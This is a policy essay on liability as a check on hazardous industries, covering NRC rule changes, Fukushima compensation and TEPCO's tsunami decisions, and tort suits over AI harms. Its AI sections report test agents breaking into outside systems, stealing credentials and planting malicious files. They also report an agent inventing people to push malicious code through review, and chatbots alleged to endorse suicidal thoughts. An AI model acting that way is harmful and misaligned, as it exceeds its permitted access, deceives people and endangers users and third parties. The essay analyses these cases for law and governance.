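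Nuclear plants must currently keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the legal limit. In July, the NRC proposed replacing this duty with fixed thresholds. Supporters of the change say the present rule makes companies spend money on reducing doses too small to matter. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked for the scientific basis of the change and noted that some plants could request higher limits for public exposure. Because courts treat federal limits as the duty that owners owe their neighbours, a higher limit could also reduce owners' liability.

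The two lawmakers worried more broadly that nobody had assessed the combined effect of so many changes. They asked what results would lead the NRC to restore a rule it had removed. The agency is making these changes while losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that "interns and fellows" would replace its most senior people.

In November the NRC also moved to narrow the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to the outside experts who had questioned the reactor near Detroit. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains that the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and would no longer have to review licence renewals or the agency's safety research. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The agency estimates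 that the rule would save less than $400,000 a year. The committee's chairman supported the change, and routine renewals may not need its attention, but insurers had called such a committee "absolutely necessary" in 1955, when they first considered covering reactors.

The liability cap does not depend on how strict the NRC's rules are. Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act in March 2024 through a spending law, Public Law 118-47. Morgan Lewis notes that the extension changed a single date. New reactors can now receive the Act's protection if the NRC licenses them before the end of 2065, and they keep it for as long as they operate.

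## Fukushima: unlimited liability and an operator that could not pay

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Seawater flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, the cooling failed, and the fuel in three reactors melted. About 160,000 people left their homes, and Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that more than 22,600 were still living as evacuees in May 2026. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had unlimited liability, whereas the Price-Anderson Act caps what American owners owe. The accident is therefore the best available test of whether unlimited liability makes a nuclear operator careful.

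### The 1961 law

Japan's 1961 Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage makes an operator strictly liable for the harm its plant causes. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Legislation in OECD and NEA Countries* (2024), only the operator is liable, so victims cannot sue the company that built the reactor. The operator must carry 120 billion yen of cover for each site and may not run a reactor without it. World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws* reports that this requirement doubled in January 2010. Private insurers do not cover earthquakes, so operators pay the government an annual fee to take on that risk, up to the same amount.

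The law exempts operators from liability for damage caused by a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". In 2011 the government refused to apply this exemption, and TEPCO, which needed public money to survive, did not insist on it. But managers deciding on tsunami defences before the accident could have hoped the exemption would cover a giant wave.

Unlimited liability did not solve the judgment-proof problem. TEPCO was one of the world's largest private utilities, with net assets of about 2.5 trillion yen, but compensation has since reached nearly five times that amount. The legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer argued in 2012 that TEPCO built its reactors as it did because it would never have to pay the full cost of a meltdown.

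### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

The reactors that melted stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and by 2009 TEPCO had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In July 2002 a government earthquake research body had concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. It estimated the chance of one within thirty years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch. When the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake would do to its plant, the company objected, and the regulator dropped the request.

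In 2008 engineers working for TEPCO finally calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Staff estimated that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. In July Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear manager who later became vice-president, told them to ask a civil engineering society to study the assumptions first. TEPCO had still built no new defences when it reported the 15.7-metre result to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

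Ramseyer's argument does not fully explain this delay. If the 6% is taken as the chance of a 15-metre wave at the plant within thirty years, a company that could lose only 2.5 trillion yen faced an expected loss of 150 billion yen, or roughly 100 billion after discounting. By this rough estimate, a wall costing tens of billions was worth building even for a company that could not pay for the full harm, as long as its managers believed the assessment and expected the wall to work. Muto's decision suggests that they doubted the assessment. They would also have had to pay for the wall at once, although the wave would probably not come during their careers.

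Other operators took more care under the same law. Tohoku Electric had built its Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, almost 15 metres above sea level. The wave there reached about 13 metres, and the reactors shut down safely. At Tokai, another operator had recently raised the wall around its cooling pumps in response to a new local tsunami estimate, and the higher wall kept most of its emergency generators working. All these companies faced unlimited liability, and their own engineers and managers determined whether they took precautions or delayed.

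### A captured regulator

Japan also licensed and inspected its reactors, so regulators should have caught the danger that liability had not prevented. In July 2012 an independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission found that the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power, but had never ordered TEPCO to act.

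The commission described regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it relied on power companies for expertise. It left many precautions against severe accidents to the companies' discretion, and their trade federation bargained over proposed rules. In the early 1990s another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, decided that reactors need not be able to withstand a long loss of power, after asking power companies to draft the reasons.

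The Diet commission found that fear of lawsuits also gave TEPCO a motive to fight new safety rules. Residents had long been suing to stop reactors, and a new rule could have helped them argue that existing plants were unsafe. Litigation therefore gave the company a reason to keep the official standard low, even though liability is supposed to make companies more careful.

### Who has paid

In August 2011 parliament passed the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (Japanese Law Translation, 2011), which created a state-backed facility to support an operator whose liability exceeds its required cover. The government gives the facility bonds. The facility cashes them as needed and passes the money to TEPCO as grants, which TEPCO uses to pay the victims.

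TEPCO received a grant in July 2026 after its 171st request for money, according to its *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026). Before that grant, it had received 11.55 trillion yen in grants and 188.9 billion yen from the government's earthquake cover. That cover, which the 1961 law required, had provided less than 2% of the money. The 188.9 billion yen exceeded the 120 billion yen of cover for one site, probably because a second TEPCO plant nearby had its own contract.

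TEPCO had paid 11.74 trillion yen in compensation by the end of July, according to its *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). About 4 trillion went to individuals and 7.6 trillion to businesses and other claims, including decontamination. Costs have far exceeded early expectations. The total was only 1.33 trillion in October 2012 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019). *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (Yamamoto, 2022) gives a government estimate of 21.5 trillion yen for all costs, including dismantling the plant. The government raised that estimate to 23.4 trillion in 2023.

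The Congressional Research Service calculates that American law would limit liability for a three-reactor accident at one site to $47.8 billion. The table uses an exchange rate of 159 yen to the dollar, the April 2026 rate in Japan IR's *Regarding Fund Disbursement from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026).

| | Trillion yen | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
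| Required cover for one Japanese site | 0.12 | 0.8 |
| TEPCO's net assets before the accident | about 2.5 | about 16 |
| US limit for a three-reactor accident | 7.6 | 47.8 |
| Compensation TEPCO had paid by July 2026 | 11.7 | 74 |
| Estimated total cost, including dismantling | 23.4 | 147 |

Compensation has therefore exceeded the American limit by more than half. The yen was much stronger when TEPCO made the early payments, so the true gap is wider. The limit is $47.8 billion if the three meltdowns count as three accidents, but it would be only $16.3 billion if a court counted them as one.

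Japanese victims received more than this limit because the government helped TEPCO pay, and it might have done so even under a cap. Without that help, TEPCO would probably have gone bankrupt, and victims would have competed with its other creditors for its remaining assets. Power companies later asked the government to adopt a cap and pay for damage above it. JAIF, an industry forum, explains that Japan kept unlimited liability because local residents would have found a cap hard to accept.

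TEPCO does not have to repay the grants directly. All nuclear operators make yearly "general contributions" to the facility, and AsiaNews' *TEPCO's losses to cost US$ 800 million to Japanese taxpayers* reports that most of this money comes from electricity bills. TEPCO also owes a "special contribution" only in years when it makes a profit, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TEPCO "Operating at a Loss, Unable to Pay Fukushima Compensation This Year"*. The facility can also sell its TEPCO shares if their price rises enough.

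In 2013 the Board of Audit, which checks the government's accounts, estimated that recovering 5 trillion yen would take up to 31 years. According to The Japan Times (2013), taxpayers would bear the 79.4 billion yen in interest. By 2022 about 8 trillion yen was outstanding, and RNA News reports that in the auditors' worst case the government would not recover it all until 2064. General contributions were then 194.6 billion yen a year. At that rate, repaying 8 trillion yen would take 41 years. Many of the people paying will be customers of companies that were not involved in the accident.

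TEPCO's shareholders lost much of their investment. The share price fell from about 2,100 yen just before the meltdowns to 661 yen in April 2026, and the state took control of the company in 2012. But the lenders lost nothing, and banks that expect a rescue have little reason to check a plant's sea walls before they lend.

### Suing the state

Many evacuees thought the standard payments were too low and sued. In March 2022 the Supreme Court upheld awards totalling 1.4 billion yen to about 3,700 people, an average of about 380,000 yen ($3,300 at the time), according to The Sun Malaysia's *Japan's top court orders damages for Fukushima victims in landmark decision*. Because liability was strict, the victims did not have to prove that TEPCO had been careless.

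Evacuees who also sued the state had to show that it should have forced TEPCO to act and that this would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court rejected their claim by three votes to one in June 2022. The majority reasoned that TEPCO, if ordered to act, would have built a wall to match the 2008 estimate. The real earthquake was far larger than the one in the estimate, and its tsunami came from a direction the wall would not have blocked, so the plant would probably have flooded anyway. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the regulator could also have required watertight doors and similar protection, which might have saved the reactors.

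Lower courts have followed the majority. In September 2026 a court in Osaka ordered TEPCO to pay 103 evacuees about 90 million yen but cleared the state, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). A month earlier, another 176 evacuees dropped their claims against the state and settled with TEPCO, which apologised to them. Their leader said they could not "endure any more exhaustion", according to nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

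The 2022 ruling gives regulators little financial reason to act on a warning. An agency that did nothing can argue that any order would have been based on the best estimate of the time, which was too low for the order to have prevented the accident. Holding the state liable might not have deterred officials from inaction anyway, since taxpayers would have paid the damages.

### Suing the managers

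Managers can ignore a danger that will ruin their company long after they leave, so some TEPCO shareholders tried to make the company's managers pay personally. They brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Fortune (2022) reports that the 48 shareholders won in July 2022, when the Tokyo District Court ordered four former heads of TEPCO to pay 13.32 trillion yen. The court found that the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to act on and that waterproofing the important rooms could have prevented the disaster. AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) describes the award as probably the largest ever in a Japanese civil case.

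No individual could pay even a thousandth of that sum, so nearly all of it added nothing to deterrence. Yet personal liability can be a strong incentive, because a manager who builds a seawall spends the company's money to protect his own. The incentive may even be too strong and lead managers to refuse risks worth taking. Yoichiro Hamabe raises this difficulty in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, where he asks how much directors should owe for accidents that are very unlikely but extremely damaging.

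The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on 6 June 2025. It held that the managers could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025) reports that the court also held that the predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate action. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, and the press had reported no decision by late 2026.

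If the ruling stands, a manager who receives an alarming estimate is legally safer asking for another study, as Muto did in 2008, than accepting the estimate. The High Court's view is still defensible, because experts disagreed about the 2002 assessment, the government's own disaster planners had not adopted it for this coast, and it is easy to overrate a warning once the disaster has happened. But if managers only have to act on warnings that experts no longer dispute, personal liability will do little to prevent rare catastrophes, because experts seldom agree about them in time.

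The criminal case against the managers also failed. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive, Ichiro Takekuro, according to *News Watch*, which is published by CNIC, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October, thirteen years after the accident. Much of what the public knows about the delay comes from the trial, where TEPCO engineers testified about the 2008 meeting and prosecutors produced internal emails. The trial took place only because a citizens' panel overruled prosecutors who had declined to bring charges.

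In March 2026 a court in Toyama refused to stop another company, Hokuriku Electric, from restarting two reactors. Kyodo's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors* quotes the judge as saying that managers normally breach no duty if they restart a plant after experts have examined its safety. This rule is clear for managers, but it also means a weak safety review would protect them. Before 2011, TEPCO's managers could likewise point to a regulator that had approved their plant.

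### Regulation after 2011

In 2012 parliament took safety regulation away from the ministry that promotes nuclear power and gave it to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its commissioners with parliament's consent. Precautions against severe accidents, once largely voluntary, became compulsory. Under a new "backfit" rule, companies must also bring reactors approved decades ago up to current requirements.

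Japan had 54 commercial reactors before the accident, and none ran between September 2013 and August 2015. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's figures imply that 33 completed reactors remained potentially usable in September 2023. The authority had cleared 17 of them under the 2013 requirements, and 12 were operating. Two more restarted in late 2024, and TEPCO restarted one at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in January 2026. Local governments and courts have also delayed restarts, so these numbers do not measure the authority's strictness alone.

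The authority has used its powers against individual plants. In 2020 a reactor at Sendai, in southern Japan, had to shut down because its owner missed the deadline for building a backup control centre designed to survive a terrorist attack. In 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it, the first such refusal under the new rules.

Closing so many reactors also did harm. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. No reactor restarted under the new rules during that period, so the estimate reflects the effects of the sudden shutdown more than those of strict licensing.

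The new authority still depends on companies for much of its evidence, as the FDA did with Vioxx. In September 2026 two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned over tampering with earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026). An independent regulator can refuse permission over false data only after discovering that the data are false.

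## AI harms under existing tort law

Drug companies and reactor owners need a regulator's permission before they start. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character Technologies needed no comparable licence, so people harmed by their systems have had to rely mostly on general tort law. In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. Families have sued over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots. The deaths have led to far more lawsuits than the break-ins, but neither has yet produced much settled law.

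### Break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports allegations that the agents stole credentials, uploaded malicious files and got into some of the company's working systems. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the known loss of data "fairly benign", since it consisted of answers to a test. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

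Other break-ins came to light later. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May, and had entered Australian government websites. Anthropic disclosed that break-ins had occurred at three organisations during tests of its models. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, two of the three did not know until Anthropic told them months later.

An organisation cannot sue over a break-in it does not know about. Asbestos workers eventually developed symptoms, whereas the victims of a break-in might never learn of it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Victims therefore depend partly on the developer to disclose an attack, and a developer that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to disclose it.

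On 29 September, a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first suit over the attack. Hugging Face is not a party. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST seeks no damages and wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to enter computers without authorisation. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

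LASST has to show that it suffered a loss itself, and it says it diverted staff and money to deal with the attack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but did not count money spent on the lawsuit as a loss. LASST is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which does not provide damages, so OpenAI would not have to pay for the harm even if it lost the case.

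Florida's attorney general, who is also suing OpenAI, asked a court on 28 September for a broader order. It would bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Such an order would be close to a licensing requirement, but the court would have no regulator's staff to decide what the guardrails should be or to inspect them.

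### Deaths after chatbot conversations

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's operator, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which she said had helped create a defective product. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) lists negligence and strict product liability among her claims.

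A judge let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death suit, go ahead in May 2025. Character and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases, on terms that OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* describes as confidential. No appeals court reviewed the judge's rulings, and other developers cannot learn the settlement amount.

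OpenAI faces many more suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025, allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT caused his suicide. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death and strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2026 a San Francisco court decided to coordinate twelve cases against the company. Those plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts because OpenAI had designed it to please its users, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

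Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegation that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that OpenAI alerted nobody. They want damages, and they want OpenAI to restrict children's access until an independent party has verified that ChatGPT is safe. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another October suit, in which parents blamed their daughter's death on a schedule from ChatGPT for reducing her epilepsy medicine.

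Plaintiffs who blame a chatbot for a teenager's suicide have better evidence than most asbestos victims had, because the chat history records what the system produced and when. Proving causation is still difficult. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death, although they make exceptions. The teenager may also have had other troubles that a jury cannot easily separate from the chatbot's influence.

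The causal chain is longer still when a user harms someone else. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. That defence would be harder to use against another woman, who says she reported her stalker, a ChatGPT user, to OpenAI. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

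### Character's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so it might have failed even without the lawsuits. Its settlements with five families were still preliminary.

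The bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits against the company, though not usually against other defendants such as Google. Families still owed money must claim it from the company's estate, which pays secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy first. Several states and foreign regulators are also pursuing the company. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company hopes to resolve their claims and the private suits together. Any buyer will probably take the business free of the old claims, as is usual in such sales.

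In early December Character proposed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, and to sell Disney a technology licence for $20 million (CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). The judge had not yet approved either sale, and state attorneys general asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. The sales alone would cover 45% to 89% of that, before costs. Creditors could recover less if the estimate undervalues the lawsuits, or more if insurers contribute.

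Google paid about $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license Character's technology and bring its founders back to Google (The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025)). That was six months after Sewell's death and two months before his mother sued. By October 2026 Character listed assets of only $50 million to $100 million. A company can therefore become judgment-proof between the harm and the judgment, even without decades of delay. Garcia avoided part of this problem by also suing Google and the founders, but a plaintiff can do that only if the other defendants contributed to the harm.

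### A hacked company's negligence claim

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's computer systems during testing, and the company spends $2 million on investigators and new security. Nobody is hurt and no equipment is damaged. To recover the money in a negligence suit, the company would have to show that the developer should have foreseen such a break-in and failed to take reasonable care to prevent it.

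Foreseeability is hardest to prove for the first victim of a new kind of harm. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control. The May attack on RubyGems would support this if OpenAI had known about it at the time, but Florida's attorney general says that many of the break-ins happened without the company's knowledge. After July, any developer would struggle to argue that a similar break-in was unforeseeable.

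LASST says OpenAI was careless because it ran the tests without the software that normally blocks dangerous hacking. A developer can answer that this software would hide the abilities the tests are meant to measure. The court would then have to decide which other precautions were reasonable in a field with almost no precedents. Kolstad and colleagues analysed this uncertainty, which can lead firms to take too little care when it is large.

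A developer might also argue that someone or something else caused the harm. Since 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes LASST's suit as a test case for who is responsible when an agent goes beyond its limits. Under the California rule, a developer can still use other defences, such as blaming an outside firm that ran the test or arguing that the victim's passwords were too weak.

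The 2026 incidents involved no human hacker. Causation would be harder to prove if a criminal had used a released model to break in, because a court may treat the deliberate crime as the real cause of the harm. Misuse of AI by terrorists or hostile states, one of the catastrophes that most worry researchers, is therefore a weaker basis for a negligence claim against the developer than an accident in the developer's own tests.

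A company that proves carelessness and causation may still recover nothing, because courts usually don't award compensation for purely financial loss in negligence cases. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas leak drove thousands of residents from a Los Angeles suburb, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court rejected the businesses' claims because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. A company hacked by an AI agent has a stronger case because the agent entered the company's own systems, but courts disagree about whether altered data is damaged property.

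The rule prevents one mistake from producing an endless series of claims, but limiting claims this way weakens deterrence most when losses spread. For example, if an AI agent disabled a payment company for a day, the company might spend $50 million on repairs while the shops that depend on it lost $5 billion. If only the payment company could recover, the developer would pay about 1% of the total harm, even if it could afford to pay for all of it.

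Computer-crime statutes may give plaintiffs a better claim. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, which Mondaq's commentator thinks makes it a poor fit for these incidents. California's equivalent lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking it after an intrusion, but only from someone who knowingly entered it or caused the entry. OpenAI's week of ignorance would help it under that statute but might look careless to a jury in a negligence case. LASST alleges that OpenAI either knew or deliberately avoided knowing.

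### Is an AI model a product?

Strict product liability does not require plaintiffs to prove carelessness, but it applies to products, not services. The Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product mainly as a tangible object. In *Garcia*, the judge treated the chatbot app as a product because the complaint concerned specific design features. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Her ruling does not bind the California courts, where OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service".

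Robin Feldman, a professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that the central question is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. A court that treats ChatGPT as a product must also decide whether its design is defective. Feldman expects judges to weigh the alleged defect against how fixing it would affect the product. For example, a filter that blocks every conversation about death might protect some teenagers but keep others from getting the help they are looking for.

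American courts have long let bystanders bring product liability claims, such as a driver hit by someone else's defective car. Mondaq's commentator therefore overstates the problem in arguing that Hugging Face could not use product liability because it never bought or relied on OpenAI's product. A more serious obstacle is that OpenAI was running the agents itself rather than supplying them to a customer. Product liability also generally excludes purely financial loss, so it gives the hacked company little help even if the model counts as a product.

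### Is testing AI abnormally dangerous?

Section 520 of the Second Restatement of Torts lists six factors for identifying the especially dangerous activities, such as blasting, that carry strict liability. The judge weighs the factors together, so a plaintiff need not satisfy every one, although Mondaq's commentator calls the list "six elements of proof".

| Factor | For the hacked company | For the developer |
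|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Agents broke into several organisations within months | The victims lost data and staff time, and nothing physical |
| The harm is likely to be great | The agents might have entered a hospital or a power company | The known theft was of test answers |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Two well-funded developers failed to prevent it | Better precautions would have stopped these break-ins |
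| The activity is not in common use | Few companies test hacking agents | Millions of people use AI |
| The place is unsuitable | A test with a route to the internet exposes strangers | The factor concerns physical surroundings, such as blasting in a city |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | The victims never agreed to take part | Tests reveal dangerous abilities before release |

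Under the factor about care, evidence that OpenAI was careless weakens a plaintiff's case for strict liability, because it suggests that ordinary care would have been enough. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the shipping of a toxic chemical that had leaked from a rail car near Chicago. It reasoned that careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. A plaintiff may still argue negligence and strict liability in the alternative.

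Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute provide better evidence that care cannot eliminate the risk. Mondaq reports that the institute found 19 unauthorised actions across 122 sessions in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to press for its approval. A court could still find that a careful tester would not have given such agents internet access.

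Porcaro supports strict liability partly because it would spare juries from deciding what careful AI research looks like. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities that threaten physical harm. Strict liability might suit an agent that shuts down a hospital's equipment better than one that copies files. But courts can apply it to such an agent only after deciding that the danger is real, and judges who have mostly seen AI agents steal test answers may be slow to decide that.

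### Europe's two directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so chatbots released earlier remain under the 1985 directive.

Under the directive, a manufacturer is strictly liable for a defective product, but the victim must still prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would help a family like Sewell's, since the directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm. The directive also removes an option in the 1985 law that let countries cap a producer's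 total liability for identical defective items.

The directive would not help Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it. It also excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for business. A developer can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law removes that defence. The defence could matter a great deal when an AI system fails in a new way.

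Businesses might have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have helped people and companies bring negligence claims under national law by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Hacked companies must therefore rely on national laws. French law generally compensates financial loss caused by fault, but German negligence law usually requires damage to a protected interest such as health or property.

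### Small verdicts and rare disasters

The chatbot suits are a reasonable test of liability for individual deaths because the families know which company to sue, they have written evidence, and a defendant as large as OpenAI can pay damages for a single death. The suits have also had effects outside court. Character introduced new limits for minors, and the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports that the high-profile cases prompted California politicians to pass chatbot safety bills. But because the settlements are confidential, researchers cannot measure how strongly the threat of damages influenced developers.

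Liability works less well for medium-sized losses such as the break-ins. A company may not detect an intrusion, and even if it does, the law may not compensate it for the loss. It may also decide that recovering its cleanup costs is not worth suing one of the most powerful firms in its industry. These are familiar reasons for a low probability of suit in Shavell's model, and regulators could reduce the detection problem by requiring developers to report incidents.

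Neither set of cases involves harm beyond what a large developer could pay, so neither can show how such a developer responds to the threat of a catastrophe. A long run of small cases could also mislead courts and insurers. Suppose one break-in in 1,000 did $1 trillion of harm and the others did $1 million each. The average harm would be about $1 billion, but there would be an even chance that each of the first 690 or so did only $1 million of harm. Juries would award about $1 million in each of those cases, because compensatory damages cover only the harm that occurred.

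## Proposals to make liability the main control on frontier AI

A developer whose AI system nearly causes a catastrophe owes compensation only for the actual harm, which may be a few million dollars. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024) that courts also charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked. He was still arguing for liability as "the central pillar of AI governance" in a February 2026 talk advertised by Harvard College (2026). He would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. His critics accept parts of this plan, but some would rely mainly on regulators, and others on insurers with a cap on what developers owe.

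### Why Weil would rely on liability

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes AI risk as an external cost, one that falls on people outside the transaction. If a model helps terrorists build a biological weapon, most victims will be neither its developer nor its customers, so the model's price does not reflect the danger. Economists usually recommend making whoever creates such a risk pay for it.

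A tax could do that, as carbon taxes do for pollution. Weil once campaigned for a carbon tax, but in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains why he thinks AI is different. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a flood to one person's car. Two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. Someone harmed by AI can also often tell which model caused the harm.

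Weil also argues that developers know more than regulators. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a government cannot prescribe the right procedure. A developer that has to pay for the risk must look for a procedure itself, or wait until researchers have better tools. Weil says a regulator has to know both how large the risk is and what to do about it, while a court only has to estimate its size.

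This overstates the regulator's difficulty. A safety test that costs $10 million is worth requiring whether it prevents $50 million of expected harm or $5 billion, so the regulator doesn't need to know which, whereas a jury applying Weil's punitive damages has to choose a figure. Weil replies that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they don't consistently err in one direction.

His third argument is that strict liability would encourage safety research. Under negligence, a developer avoids liability by following established safety practices, and a court would not normally ask whether the developer should have built the model. Weil compares this to a road accident, in which the court asks whether the driver was speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy car. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite,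 for which the law already imposes strict liability. Under strict liability, any new method that reduces harm saves the developer money. This incentive is weaker for discoveries that competitors can copy, so Weil would add prizes and subsidies for those.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem, so Weil wants to collect damages for the largest risks earlier, when a smaller accident reveals them.

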